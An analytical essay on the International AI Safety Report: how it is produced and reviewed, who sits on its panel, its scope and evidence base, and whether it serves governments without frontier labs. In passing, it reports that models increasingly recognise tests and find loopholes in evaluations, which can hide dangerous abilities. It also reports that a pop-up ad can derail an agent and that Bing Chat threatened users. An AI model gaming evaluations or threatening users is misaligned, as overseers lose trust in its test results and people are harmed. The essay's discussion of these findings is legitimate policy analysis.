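# The International AI Safety Report as an evidence base for governments without frontier labs

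## How the report is commissioned, written and reviewed

The International AI Safety Report is an expert review of what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage them. The UK government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and experts nominated by governments and international bodies comment on the drafts. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025, two short Key Updates, and the second full edition in February 2026.

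The report covers general-purpose AI, which means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating images or operating a computer. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable ones, and most governments have no such company in their jurisdiction. Those governments (called "smaller states" here, though they include India and Brazil) can clearly use a free expert review on which some of their own nominees advise. Whether they get an independent picture or the developers' own account some months late depends a good deal on how the report is produced.

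### Seeing the frontier from outside

In the second full edition of the Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute 64.5% of the world's notable AI models in 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China, which leaves about 11% for all other countries. "Notable" is a loose standard (roughly, a model that advanced the state of the art or found wide use), so the very best models probably come from even fewer places than these figures suggest. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that added safeguards because they could not rule out misuse of their new models for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind is American-owned with its headquarters in London.

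Cost is much of the reason so few countries have frontier labs. The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Of the twelve language systems it gives as examples, eight come from American or Chinese companies, and the other four come from Switzerland, Canada, South Korea and France. Developers in other countries can therefore build respectable models, but staying at the frontier is harder.

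A government without a frontier developer can buy access to the finished products, read what the companies publish about them, and download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may copy and run. Bengio and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, so a competent national laboratory can examine something fairly close to the frontier. But such a government ordinarily cannot examine a closed model before release or see tests that a company has kept private. The 2026 edition acknowledges that developers have "incentives to keep important information proprietary". The resulting gap between what developers know and what outsiders can find out is usually called information asymmetry.

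Some of these governments also have little domestic AI use to learn from. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%, by the same edition's estimate.

### From Bletchley to the second edition

The mandate appears in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement the UK government issued on 2 November 2023 as host of the Bletchley summit. The countries at the summit agreed to support an international and independent report on "frontier AI". It would summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. Britain commissioned Bengio as Chair and promised to provide the secretariat, and the participating countries would send experts to an advisory panel.

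Three months later the UK government announced the panel's members and a set of working principles. Its press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one inspiration. Both provide a standing scientific review that many governments can treat as common ground. However, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and the Report has no such step.

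The UK government published the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on 17 May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul. The team had about six months to prepare it. In his foreword, Bengio (2024) called it "only the beginning of a journey" and promised to add evidence and viewpoints that it had missed. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts and came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit in February.

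In October 2025 the team issued the first Key Update, a short report on one theme, because the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", as Bengio wrote in the foreword. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight of AI systems. The second Key Update, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, the date on its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). It draws on evidence from before December 2025.

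| Publication | Date | Summit | Nominating bodies on the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim edition | May 2024 | Seoul | 30 countries, EU, UN |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Paris | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | none | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | none | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | India | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |

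### From first draft to published text

The Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, who joins the writing group and the content, down to the wording, under the principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Officials wrote those rules for the interim and first full editions and intended to review them before any later one. The 2026 edition describes a broadly similar process. Planning for that edition ran from February to July 2025.

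For the 2026 report, the Chair had a writing team of two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most work at universities or at research and policy organisations such as Epoch AI, SaferAI and the Carnegie Endowment. A few list themselves as independent.

Outside specialists in each subject read the early drafts. The writers revise these and combine them into one draft, which goes to a much wider group of readers. The Expert Advisory Panel, made up of government and international nominees, reads it, as do the senior advisers. There were 24 senior advisers in 2026, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The draft also goes to representatives of about thirty civil society organisations, from the Ada Lovelace Institute to the African Centre for Technology Studies,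 and of eighteen companies, including several frontier developers.

All these readers send comments. According to the 2026 edition, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". No reviewer can require a change, whether it is a company or a ministry's nominee.

Under the 2024 procedures, the panel should meet at least twice during the development of each report, with the Chair presiding, and the secretariat collates its comments. If members disagree about a passage, the Chair and secretariat seek consensus, and the Chair decides if they find none. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may ask for the differing view to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views" for this purpose. A smaller state with a nominee on the panel can therefore see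 the text early, spend some hours with its authors and ask for any dissent to be published.

### What the writers work from

The Report's team has no laboratory and tests no models. The closest it has come to producing new material was for the 2026 edition, when the writers developed capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios for 2030 with the OECD. Everything else is synthesis, so the quality of an edition depends on what other people have published by the time the writers stop reading. Under the Report's procedures, writers should use only high-quality sources, but not all of these have to be peer-reviewed because the field moves so quickly.

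Much of the evidence on what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions used to compare models. One benchmark in the report, Humanity's Last Exam, has over 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote in more than 100 subjects. The best models answered about 26% of them correctly in August 2025, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, and that a high score on well-defined problems does not guarantee good work on messier ones. They add that testers run most evaluations only in English, which may lead readers to overestimate how well models perform in other languages, a practical limitation for a government in Jakarta or Kigali.

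Developers supply a second stream of evidence. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Independent evaluators, such as the research group METR or the UK AI Security Institute, run their own tests. The Report uses material from both developers and evaluators, and marks references from the AI industry with an asterisk.

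The writers also face what they call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or even harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed. The writers respond by stating what researchers know as concretely as they can and marking the gaps. They don't tell governments whether to act early or wait.

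The ban on recommendations is easy to overlook. The International Institute for Sustainable Development titled its summary of the 2026 edition *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and told readers that the experts recommend layering several approaches to risk management. Bengio and colleagues actually wrote that layering "offers more robust risk management", which a busy official could easily read as advice. But a finding that several layers of safeguards work better than one doesn't settle which layers a country with a small regulator should pay for first, or whether it should pay for any of them before schools or hospitals.

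### Who sits on the panel

Descriptions of the Report often mention the backing of "over 30 countries and international organisations", which can be misread as more than 30 countries. In their web announcement of the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative, making 32 in total.

Nine of the 29 countries are European (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Ukraine). Seven are in South and East Asia (China, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines), and four are in the Middle East (Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and, if counted there, Türkiye). Four are in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile), three are in Africa (Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria), and the other two are Australia and New Zealand. The list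 derives from the countries represented at Bletchley, with two differences. New Zealand was not represented there but had joined by the interim edition. The United States had a nominee for the interim and first full editions but is missing from the 2026 list.

Most of these governments are smaller states in the sense used here. China is an exception, and Britain is a partial one because it hosts Google DeepMind and runs its own testing institute. But the panel covers only a fraction of the world's smaller states. Six EU members have their own nominee, and the other 21 share the EU's. About 140 other countries are connected to the panel only through the UN's or the OECD's nominee, and only three African governments have a seat.

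The nominees' backgrounds vary. In the January 2025 edition, Chile's was an academic at a technical university, Kenya's worked in the ministry for information technology and Japan's came from Sony. Australia's member for 2026 was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Seats can also be temporarily vacant. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025, when planning for the 2026 edition ended, has "awaiting nomination" beside both Australia and the Philippines. According to the same notice, members' role also includes sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries.

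The editions state that the panel provided "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. A country's name on the list means only that an expert its government chose had the chance to read and comment, so it does not show that the government agrees with the text.

### The narrower scope of 2026

In the first full edition, Bengio and the 2025 team gave sections to bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, as well as to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The 2026 team cut the first four topics and restricted the Report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The Report now covers criminal misuse and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects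 on jobs, and a newer subject, the effect of AI on people's ability to make their own choices.

Bengio gives two reasons in his foreword for narrowing the Report. He argues that careful analysis is most useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower Report would complement other efforts, in particular the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The first is a good reason from a smaller state's point of view, because its own experts are least able to check claims about the frontier. The second depended on a panel that had not yet published anything. According to the UN, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the same month the narrower edition appeared.

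The UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, including environmental implications and human rights, so the environment is now covered there, and bias and privacy may be too. Copyright is not listed by name. Officials drafting copyright rules will still find more in the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report than in its successor.

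The 2026 edition also dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on the global divide in AI research and development and on market concentration, meaning dependence on a few suppliers and the danger that many services fail together. The 2026 team's note on the change does not mention these two sections, which were the parts of the 2025 edition most directly about countries that use frontier AI but do not build it.

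## The case that the report gives smaller states an independent picture

Bengio's team tests no models, so defenders of the International AI Safety Report base their claim of independence on how the team judges existing studies. People who don't work for the developers choose which studies to use, decide how far to trust each one and add the qualifications. A government with no frontier lab gets the benefit of their judgement for free.

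The technology news site DIGIT quotes Bengio describing a report by independent experts that "serves as a common basis for policymakers". The UK government describes it as "international, independent, and inclusive", and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, promised a "global handbook on AI safety" in its announcement, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*. In a foreword to the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the Report should help readers "shape national strategies", while acknowledging "significant evidence gaps" in how the world manages AI risk. According to Mila, Bengio and his co-chair on the UN Scientific Panel later made the same case for that panel's report, calling it a baseline for governments everywhere, including those outside the handful of countries where companies develop AI.

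### Who does the weighing

A developer may accurately report that its model solved 80% of a set of programming problems. A ministry still needs to know whether other tests give similar results, whether the problems resemble real work, and whether the model could safely maintain the tax office's software. The developer has an interest in giving answers that favor its model. Someone without that interest can give better answers from the same numbers, so on this view who interprets a test matters more than who ran it.

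The writing team came mostly from universities and policy organisations and, according to Bengio and colleagues, had "full discretion" over the content. Of the two lead writers, Stephen Clare lists himself as independent and Carina Prunkl works at Inria, France's national institute for computing research. CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast episode with Clare and Stephen Casper, introduces Casper as an MIT doctoral student who wrote the section on technical safeguards, so the person who assessed how well the companies' safeguards work was not on a company's staff.

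Each section of the 2026 edition also lists gaps in its evidence. The introduction sorts the risks by how well researchers have established them, which a company has little reason to do at a product launch. There is solid empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cyber security vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

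Bengio defends this caution as useful to governments. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, a summary of a session with Singapore's Josephine Teo, reports his argument that rigour and humility keep officials from basing policy on false claims. He was more openly worried in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published with the 2026 edition, where he said that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year" and that risk management was falling behind. He discussed the prospects for an international agreement as a researcher, not as Chair. A ministry that finds him too alarmed can still use the report, because it sets out the uncertainties.

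Without the Report, an official in that ministry would probably read company announcements, press coverage of them and whatever papers they happened to find. Two parts of the 2026 edition, on testing and on progress to 2030, show most clearly how much the Report adds to those sources.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They base the idea on scattered findings. Leaked test questions can inflate scores, and most developers don't track or disclose these leaks. Real work is also messier than the tests. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an agent's whole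 task.

How capable an AI system appears also depends on the success rate required. Researchers measure software tasks by how long a human professional takes to do them. In 2025 the best systems completed about half of the tasks that took a little over two hours, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that took about 25 minutes. The 25-minute figure is more useful to a buyer who needs dependable work.

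Many smaller states have a further reason to discount the headline scores. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. The 12% figure is more useful to Ethiopia's education ministry than a record score on an American law exam.

All these findings suggest that tests overstate how useful models are. But tests can understate dangerous abilities. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. Results also vary with the exact prompt, which makes it hard to prove that a model *can't* do something. Officials should therefore discount a high score for usefulness and take only limited comfort from a clean safety test. I doubt many would learn both lessons from a single company's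 release documents. However, the report can usually give only the direction of the error, so a health ministry may learn that a biology test could have missed something, but not how much.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Companies also make predictions, and a government without inside knowledge has even less to check those against. The report's 2026 edition uses scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper combines a literature review, interviews with nine experts and extrapolations from test results, and covers information up to October 2025. An OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios.

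The table outlines the four. The last column gives the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI systems would complete in at least half of attempts by mid-2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumed growth in task length | Software task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025, needing detailed prompts and review | Levels off at double the starting length | 4 hours |
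| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators working from high-level directions | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at cognitive tasks | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month |

The starting length is 137 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which implies 24-hour days, so "24 days" means 576 hours of human work, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks. An official who assumed eight-hour working days would underestimate the third scenario by a factor of three.

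The paper also rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. Systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, those scores stay the same; if it accelerates, seven of them reach 5 and the two physical ones reach 4.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. The experts they interviewed expected performance in line with slowing or continuing progress, though all thought a wide range was plausible. The top scenario is very sensitive to its assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues call its 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary". With a 30% speed-up, the same capabilities would arrive in 2027, and with a 3% speed-up, they would arrive in 2034.

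Much depends on whether AI speeds up AI research, and the evidence on this conflicted. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which coding assistants raised the rate of completed tasks by 26%. In a different trial, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. Bengio and colleagues add a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the condition that AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

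The slowest scenario, a plateau soon after 2025, is already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI in math* includes a record for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its mathematics index in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that plateau. But a planner who took all four scenarios seriously in February would at least have considered the faster ones.

None of the nine interviewees works for a frontier developer, and nine national delegations contributed, including those of Brazil, India, Greece and Slovenia. However, seven of the interviewees are the Report's own Chair or senior advisers. The scenarios therefore offer a view from outside the frontier developers but little independent check on the Report.

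Britain can do this kind of work for itself. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, draws on the country's AI Security Institute and on experts from government, universities and industry. Many smaller states have no comparable institute or pool of experts.

### What the forecasters expected

The team sought numerical odds from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies. For many questions, each expert gave a median forecast, plus a lower and an upper one to show how unsure they were. The experts also explained their reasons in writing, and a typical survey took 44 minutes.

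Bengio and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1%, and to assist with 18% of US working hours, up from about 4%.

The panel expected slower progress than the heads of the leading labs, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid-progress scenario closest to those predictions, and 28% to one in which progress nearly stopped. Panel members from industry gave much the same forecasts as everyone else. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government that had heard only from the lab leaders would not know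 that most specialists expected slower progress, or how unsure they were.

Independent forecasters can be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts from a separate survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a cyber security benchmark, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Given the 2025 FrontierMath score, the panel's forecast of 55% for 2027 looks cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute has since put new questions to its panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which officials should check before they reuse the older numbers.

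An outside reading of the evidence also needs to be careful, and the treatment of progress to 2030 has slips. Bengio and colleagues call the FrontierMath problems in the forecast "undergraduate-level", whereas Murphy and colleagues compare them with problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The same section puts the possible growth by 2030 in training compute, the computing power used to build the largest models, at 125-fold in its summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the text. The first figure reflects three years of fivefold annual growth and the second reflects five. A ministry without its own specialists may miss the discrepancy and copy whichever figure it reads first.

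### A careful reading of a skewed literature

Selection can draw only on what people have published. If developers publish the tests that went well, and academics study whichever models and tasks they can most easily access, even a careful review will describe a skewed sample. Adding more experts doesn't fix this, because they can correct one another's mistakes but not a bias in the material they all share. Medicine has had the same problem with drug trials. When sponsors withheld poor results, reviewers who carefully pooled the published trials still overrated the drugs. I think this is the most serious objection to the argument from selection and weighing.

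The International AI Safety Report concedes part of this objection when it calls the evidence "uneven". Its approach also suggests that readers who know which way a sample is skewed can correct for it. The evaluation gap it describes, for example, gives officials a reason to discount performance claims, whoever published them. The Report also includes findings that no developer had much reason to produce, such as those on the slower programmers and the questions about Ethiopia. A smaller state that dropped the Report because of this skew would be worse off, since company announcements and press coverage have the same skew and usually correct for it less.

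This reply is fairly convincing about how useful models are, because anyone with a subscription can test whether a model helps with real work, and many academics have. It is weaker on the most serious risks. Developers relied on their own tests when they decided to add safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. The International AI Safety Report could describe that decision and explain why it mattered, but there was much less evidence to check it against.

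## The case that the report passes on developers' evidence late

A ministry in a smaller state could have learned about the 2025 safeguards against biological misuse from the companies' system cards around the middle of that year. The second Key Update covered them in November, and Bengio and colleagues listed them in February 2026 among the main developments since their previous edition. These later accounts added context and had the backing of a panel of government nominees, but they still relied on tests that the companies had designed, run and chosen to describe.

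A critic of the International AI Safety Report can generalize from cases like this. Developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish, so their choices shape the findings of any review limited to public literature. Drafting and review then delay those findings by months. The report also carries the authority of a Turing Award winner and a panel of government nominees, so readers mistake a company's account for a neutral one. If all this is right, the report gives a smaller state much the same information it could have found on the companies' websites, but later and misleadingly presented as neutral.

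### From a company's test to an international finding

Companies have reasons to keep bad results to themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. The paper also quotes a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help an opposing lawyer in court. A company that heeds this warning may have no written record of a flaw to disclose.

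On the CSIS podcast, Casper, who is also one of the Report's writers, made a similar point about cyberattacks. Anthropic had disclosed an attack in which AI agents did most of the work. Casper said it might be the only incident of its kind, or it might be like a cockroach, where seeing one usually means there are a hundred more. Stephen Clare, the Report's lead writer and also a guest, said systematic figures on AI-generated scams and intimate images are rare, so the writers relied more on media reports and whatever companies happened to disclose.

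Companies want their products to look good, so their claims about usefulness clearly skew upward. The direction of the skew in evidence about danger is disputed. Casper's cockroach comparison suggests that published incidents understate the problem. But Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that warnings of existential risk "function as free advertising" for the industry because they make its products sound powerful. A company that says its model might help build a weapon could partly be boasting, as Salvaggio's argument implies, or it could be making a damaging admission that invites regulation. An official in Nairobi who can't tell which interpretation is right doesn't know whether to adjust the published evidence up or down.

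The Report's standing makes the adjustment less likely. Gregory Allen, host of the CSIS podcast, called it the closest thing on Earth to a scientific consensus on AI. According to Digital Watch's summary, a speaker named Nelson, probably the senior adviser Alondra Nelson, explained that the Report aims to provide a "ground truth". Those may be fair descriptions of the writers' care and ambition, but reading a company's test carefully doesn't make it independent.

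The asterisks on industry sources should help with this problem, but the 2026 edition's one-page list of key developments has no references and therefore no asterisks. For cyberattacks, the list does attribute the evidence to "security analyses by AI companies". For biological weapons, it refers only to "pre-deployment testing" without identifying who did the testing, and a hurried reader may not think to ask.

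### How far companies shape the research

The writers read academic papers as well as system cards, and the papers could in principle provide a counterweight. Three studies from 2025 examine how far companies shape AI research more widely, and they criticise the literature rather than the International AI Safety Report.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

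By this count, the companies produced fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities (1,527 against 3,578), but their papers had more citations (119,845 against 78,858). In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The gap in the number of safety papers was much smaller, although Google DeepMind still published more than any single university.

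Strauss and colleagues also looked for missing topics. The companies' most cited safety work was on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. A keyword search for eight areas of real-world risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, matched only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The search found nine company papers and 53 academic ones on medicine in just over five years, which is little evidence for a health ministry that wants to put a chatbot in its clinics. It found no papers on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them.

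Access to data is part of the explanation. Companies hold the logs that show how people use their systems, while outsiders work from press reports of incidents and a few released collections of chats. But academics neglected these topics almost as much as companies did, so the companies' priorities can't fully explain the neglect. The method also has limits, because a keyword search misses papers that use different words and the sample leaves out system cards, where companies report many of their safety tests.

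The 2026 edition only partly follows this pattern. Bengio and colleagues added a section on human autonomy that covers AI companions, one of the neglected topics, and complained there that researchers have little access to real conversations. But they also dropped bias, which Strauss and colleagues found only academics still study, and copyright, which hardly anyone in their sample studied. Bengio gave other reasons for the narrower scope, and the overlap doesn't show that companies influenced it. Even so, the Report now concentrates more on subjects that the companies like to study.

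Casper and colleagues make a broader argument, without new data. They criticise calls for "evidence-based" AI policy that would hold regulators to a high standard of proof. Companies disclose selectively, some harms are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect certain risks, as governments did when tobacco companies kept asking for more research.

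Much of Casper and colleagues' case concerns who produces the research. They point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding from one. This is good reason to suspect a bias, but it doesn't measure the bias's size.

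Casper and colleagues would require developers to produce the missing evidence. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying rules on *what* developers may build, but they think it strengthens the case for rules on *how* developers work, such as registering models, reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments. They list fifteen such measures and check seven jurisdictions against them. In February 2025 Britain, which had commissioned the Report, met only one of the fifteen, by having an AI institute. They don't treat the Report as part of the problem, and they quote its interim edition to support their point about hard-to-measure harms.

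In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022, to try to measure the influence of money. They identified funders mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. Industry funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. They suggest the fall after 2020 may reflect companies publishing instead on preprint servers and their own websites, where no conference reviewer checks the work first.

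| Funding | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | "High impact" share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The percentages in the last column are the headline result, but they are less reliable than they look because the threshold for "high impact" differs between groups. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from a five-year period have at least 570 citations each, so the threshold is 570 citations for industry-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. The medians are a safer comparison. The median industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one, and more than eight times as many as the median paper with no recorded funding.

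The difference in reach is real, but funding explains little of it. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that this accounts for 13.3% of the variance. A correlation of that size normally accounts for less than 2%. Industry-funded papers also cited one another only slightly more than average, and this tendency was stronger in the other two groups. Some company papers are popular because they introduce useful tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software. The study covers AI research in general, so it can't show that company money changes what researchers conclude about risk.

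Together, the three studies support a weaker claim than the critic needs. Companies greatly influence which AI research gets noticed, and probably which questions researchers can answer at all. But a review doesn't have to choose papers by citation count, and it can cite a company's paper in order to disagree with it.

### The published critics are writing about the UN

Nobody appears to have published this argument against the International AI Safety Report in full. This section pieces it together from studies of the literature, remarks by the Report's writers, and criticism of a different body, the UN Scientific Panel.

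The closest published version of this argument is *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. They were responding to the panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments on their own systems, but it based its claims about capabilities heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and forecasts of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete will double. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel never explained how it corrected for this. They say they have no evidence of capture by industry, and ask the panel to publish its methods and its members' interests.

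Salvaggio also criticises the UN panel for relying on benchmarks without admitting how little they measure. He worries that its evidence base "could be the sole frame of reference" for countries without their own AI research capacity.

Some of this applies to the International AI Safety Report, which also uses benchmarks and task lengths. Salvaggio's worry about a sole frame of reference fits the report at least as well, since it has been available to smaller states for longer. His complaint about benchmarks doesn't fit, because Bengio and colleagues explain at length why good scores often fail to predict real performance. The objection from Tucker and colleagues partly applies, because an asterisk marks claims that came from industry but doesn't show how much less weight, if any, the writers gave them.

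### Critics on the writing team

Defenders of the Report can reasonably reply that several prominent critics of the industry, including Casper, helped to produce it. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, was in the 2026 writing group, and Arvind Narayanan and Inria's Gaël Varoquaux were senior advisers. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about the risks and hype around AI. In *AI*, a set of slides for a talk, Varoquaux (2025) warned of "the economics of capture" as large technology companies concentrate power.

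Casper told CSIS that "one very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph in the 2026 edition and failed to get it changed.

Kapoor's work shows what a sceptic can add without inside access. According to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor led the 2025 edition's section on open models and argued for looking at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what existing technology allows. His example was a 2023 class at MIT that showed how a language model could help someone create a biological weapon. Kapoor said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. Outsiders can make that comparison only when they can see what the model provided. If a company reports that its model helped novices but withholds the questions and answers for security reasons, Kapoor can point out that the comparison is missing, but he can't make it himself.

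The critics also disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues criticise Narayanan and Kapoor for advising policymakers not to act on speculative estimates of risk. They are harsher about a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, whose seventeen authors included Narayanan, Varoquaux and Rishi Bommasani, another of the Report's writers. They say five of the seventeen, including Varoquaux, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Kapoor told Ali that the Report is valuable because it finds consensus among people with "wildly different opinions". A team with this much internal disagreement is unlikely to adopt one camp's view unchallenged, but these critics are not united in opposing company evidence.

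Their presence makes it hard to believe that the writers simply accept what companies tell them. But it helps much less with evidence that companies never release, because a sceptic on the team reads the same system cards as everyone else. Casper acknowledged on the CSIS podcast that researchers still don't have a good idea of how many serious AI-assisted cyberattacks have taken place, though he hoped that new laws would bring out more information in time for the 2027 edition.

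## Who controls what the report says

Casper's story about a company that failed to change a paragraph is one writer's account of one case. Outsiders can't tell how many other changes companies or governments asked for, or how many they got. But they can check who has which powers over the text of the International AI Safety Report, and what happened in the few public cases where someone influential wanted something different.

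### Britain as sponsor

The British government has more ways to influence the Report than any other. It commissioned the work and owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, which organises the drafting. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the institute and five at Mila in Montreal. The January 2025 edition listed eight and two, and the interim edition listed only one person from Mila. A British minister has written or co-written a foreword to each edition.

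Britain publishes the Report under an open licence, so the copyright does little to restrict reuse. A ministry in Kigali can translate the Report, shorten it or copy whole chapters without asking the British government, as long as it credits the source.

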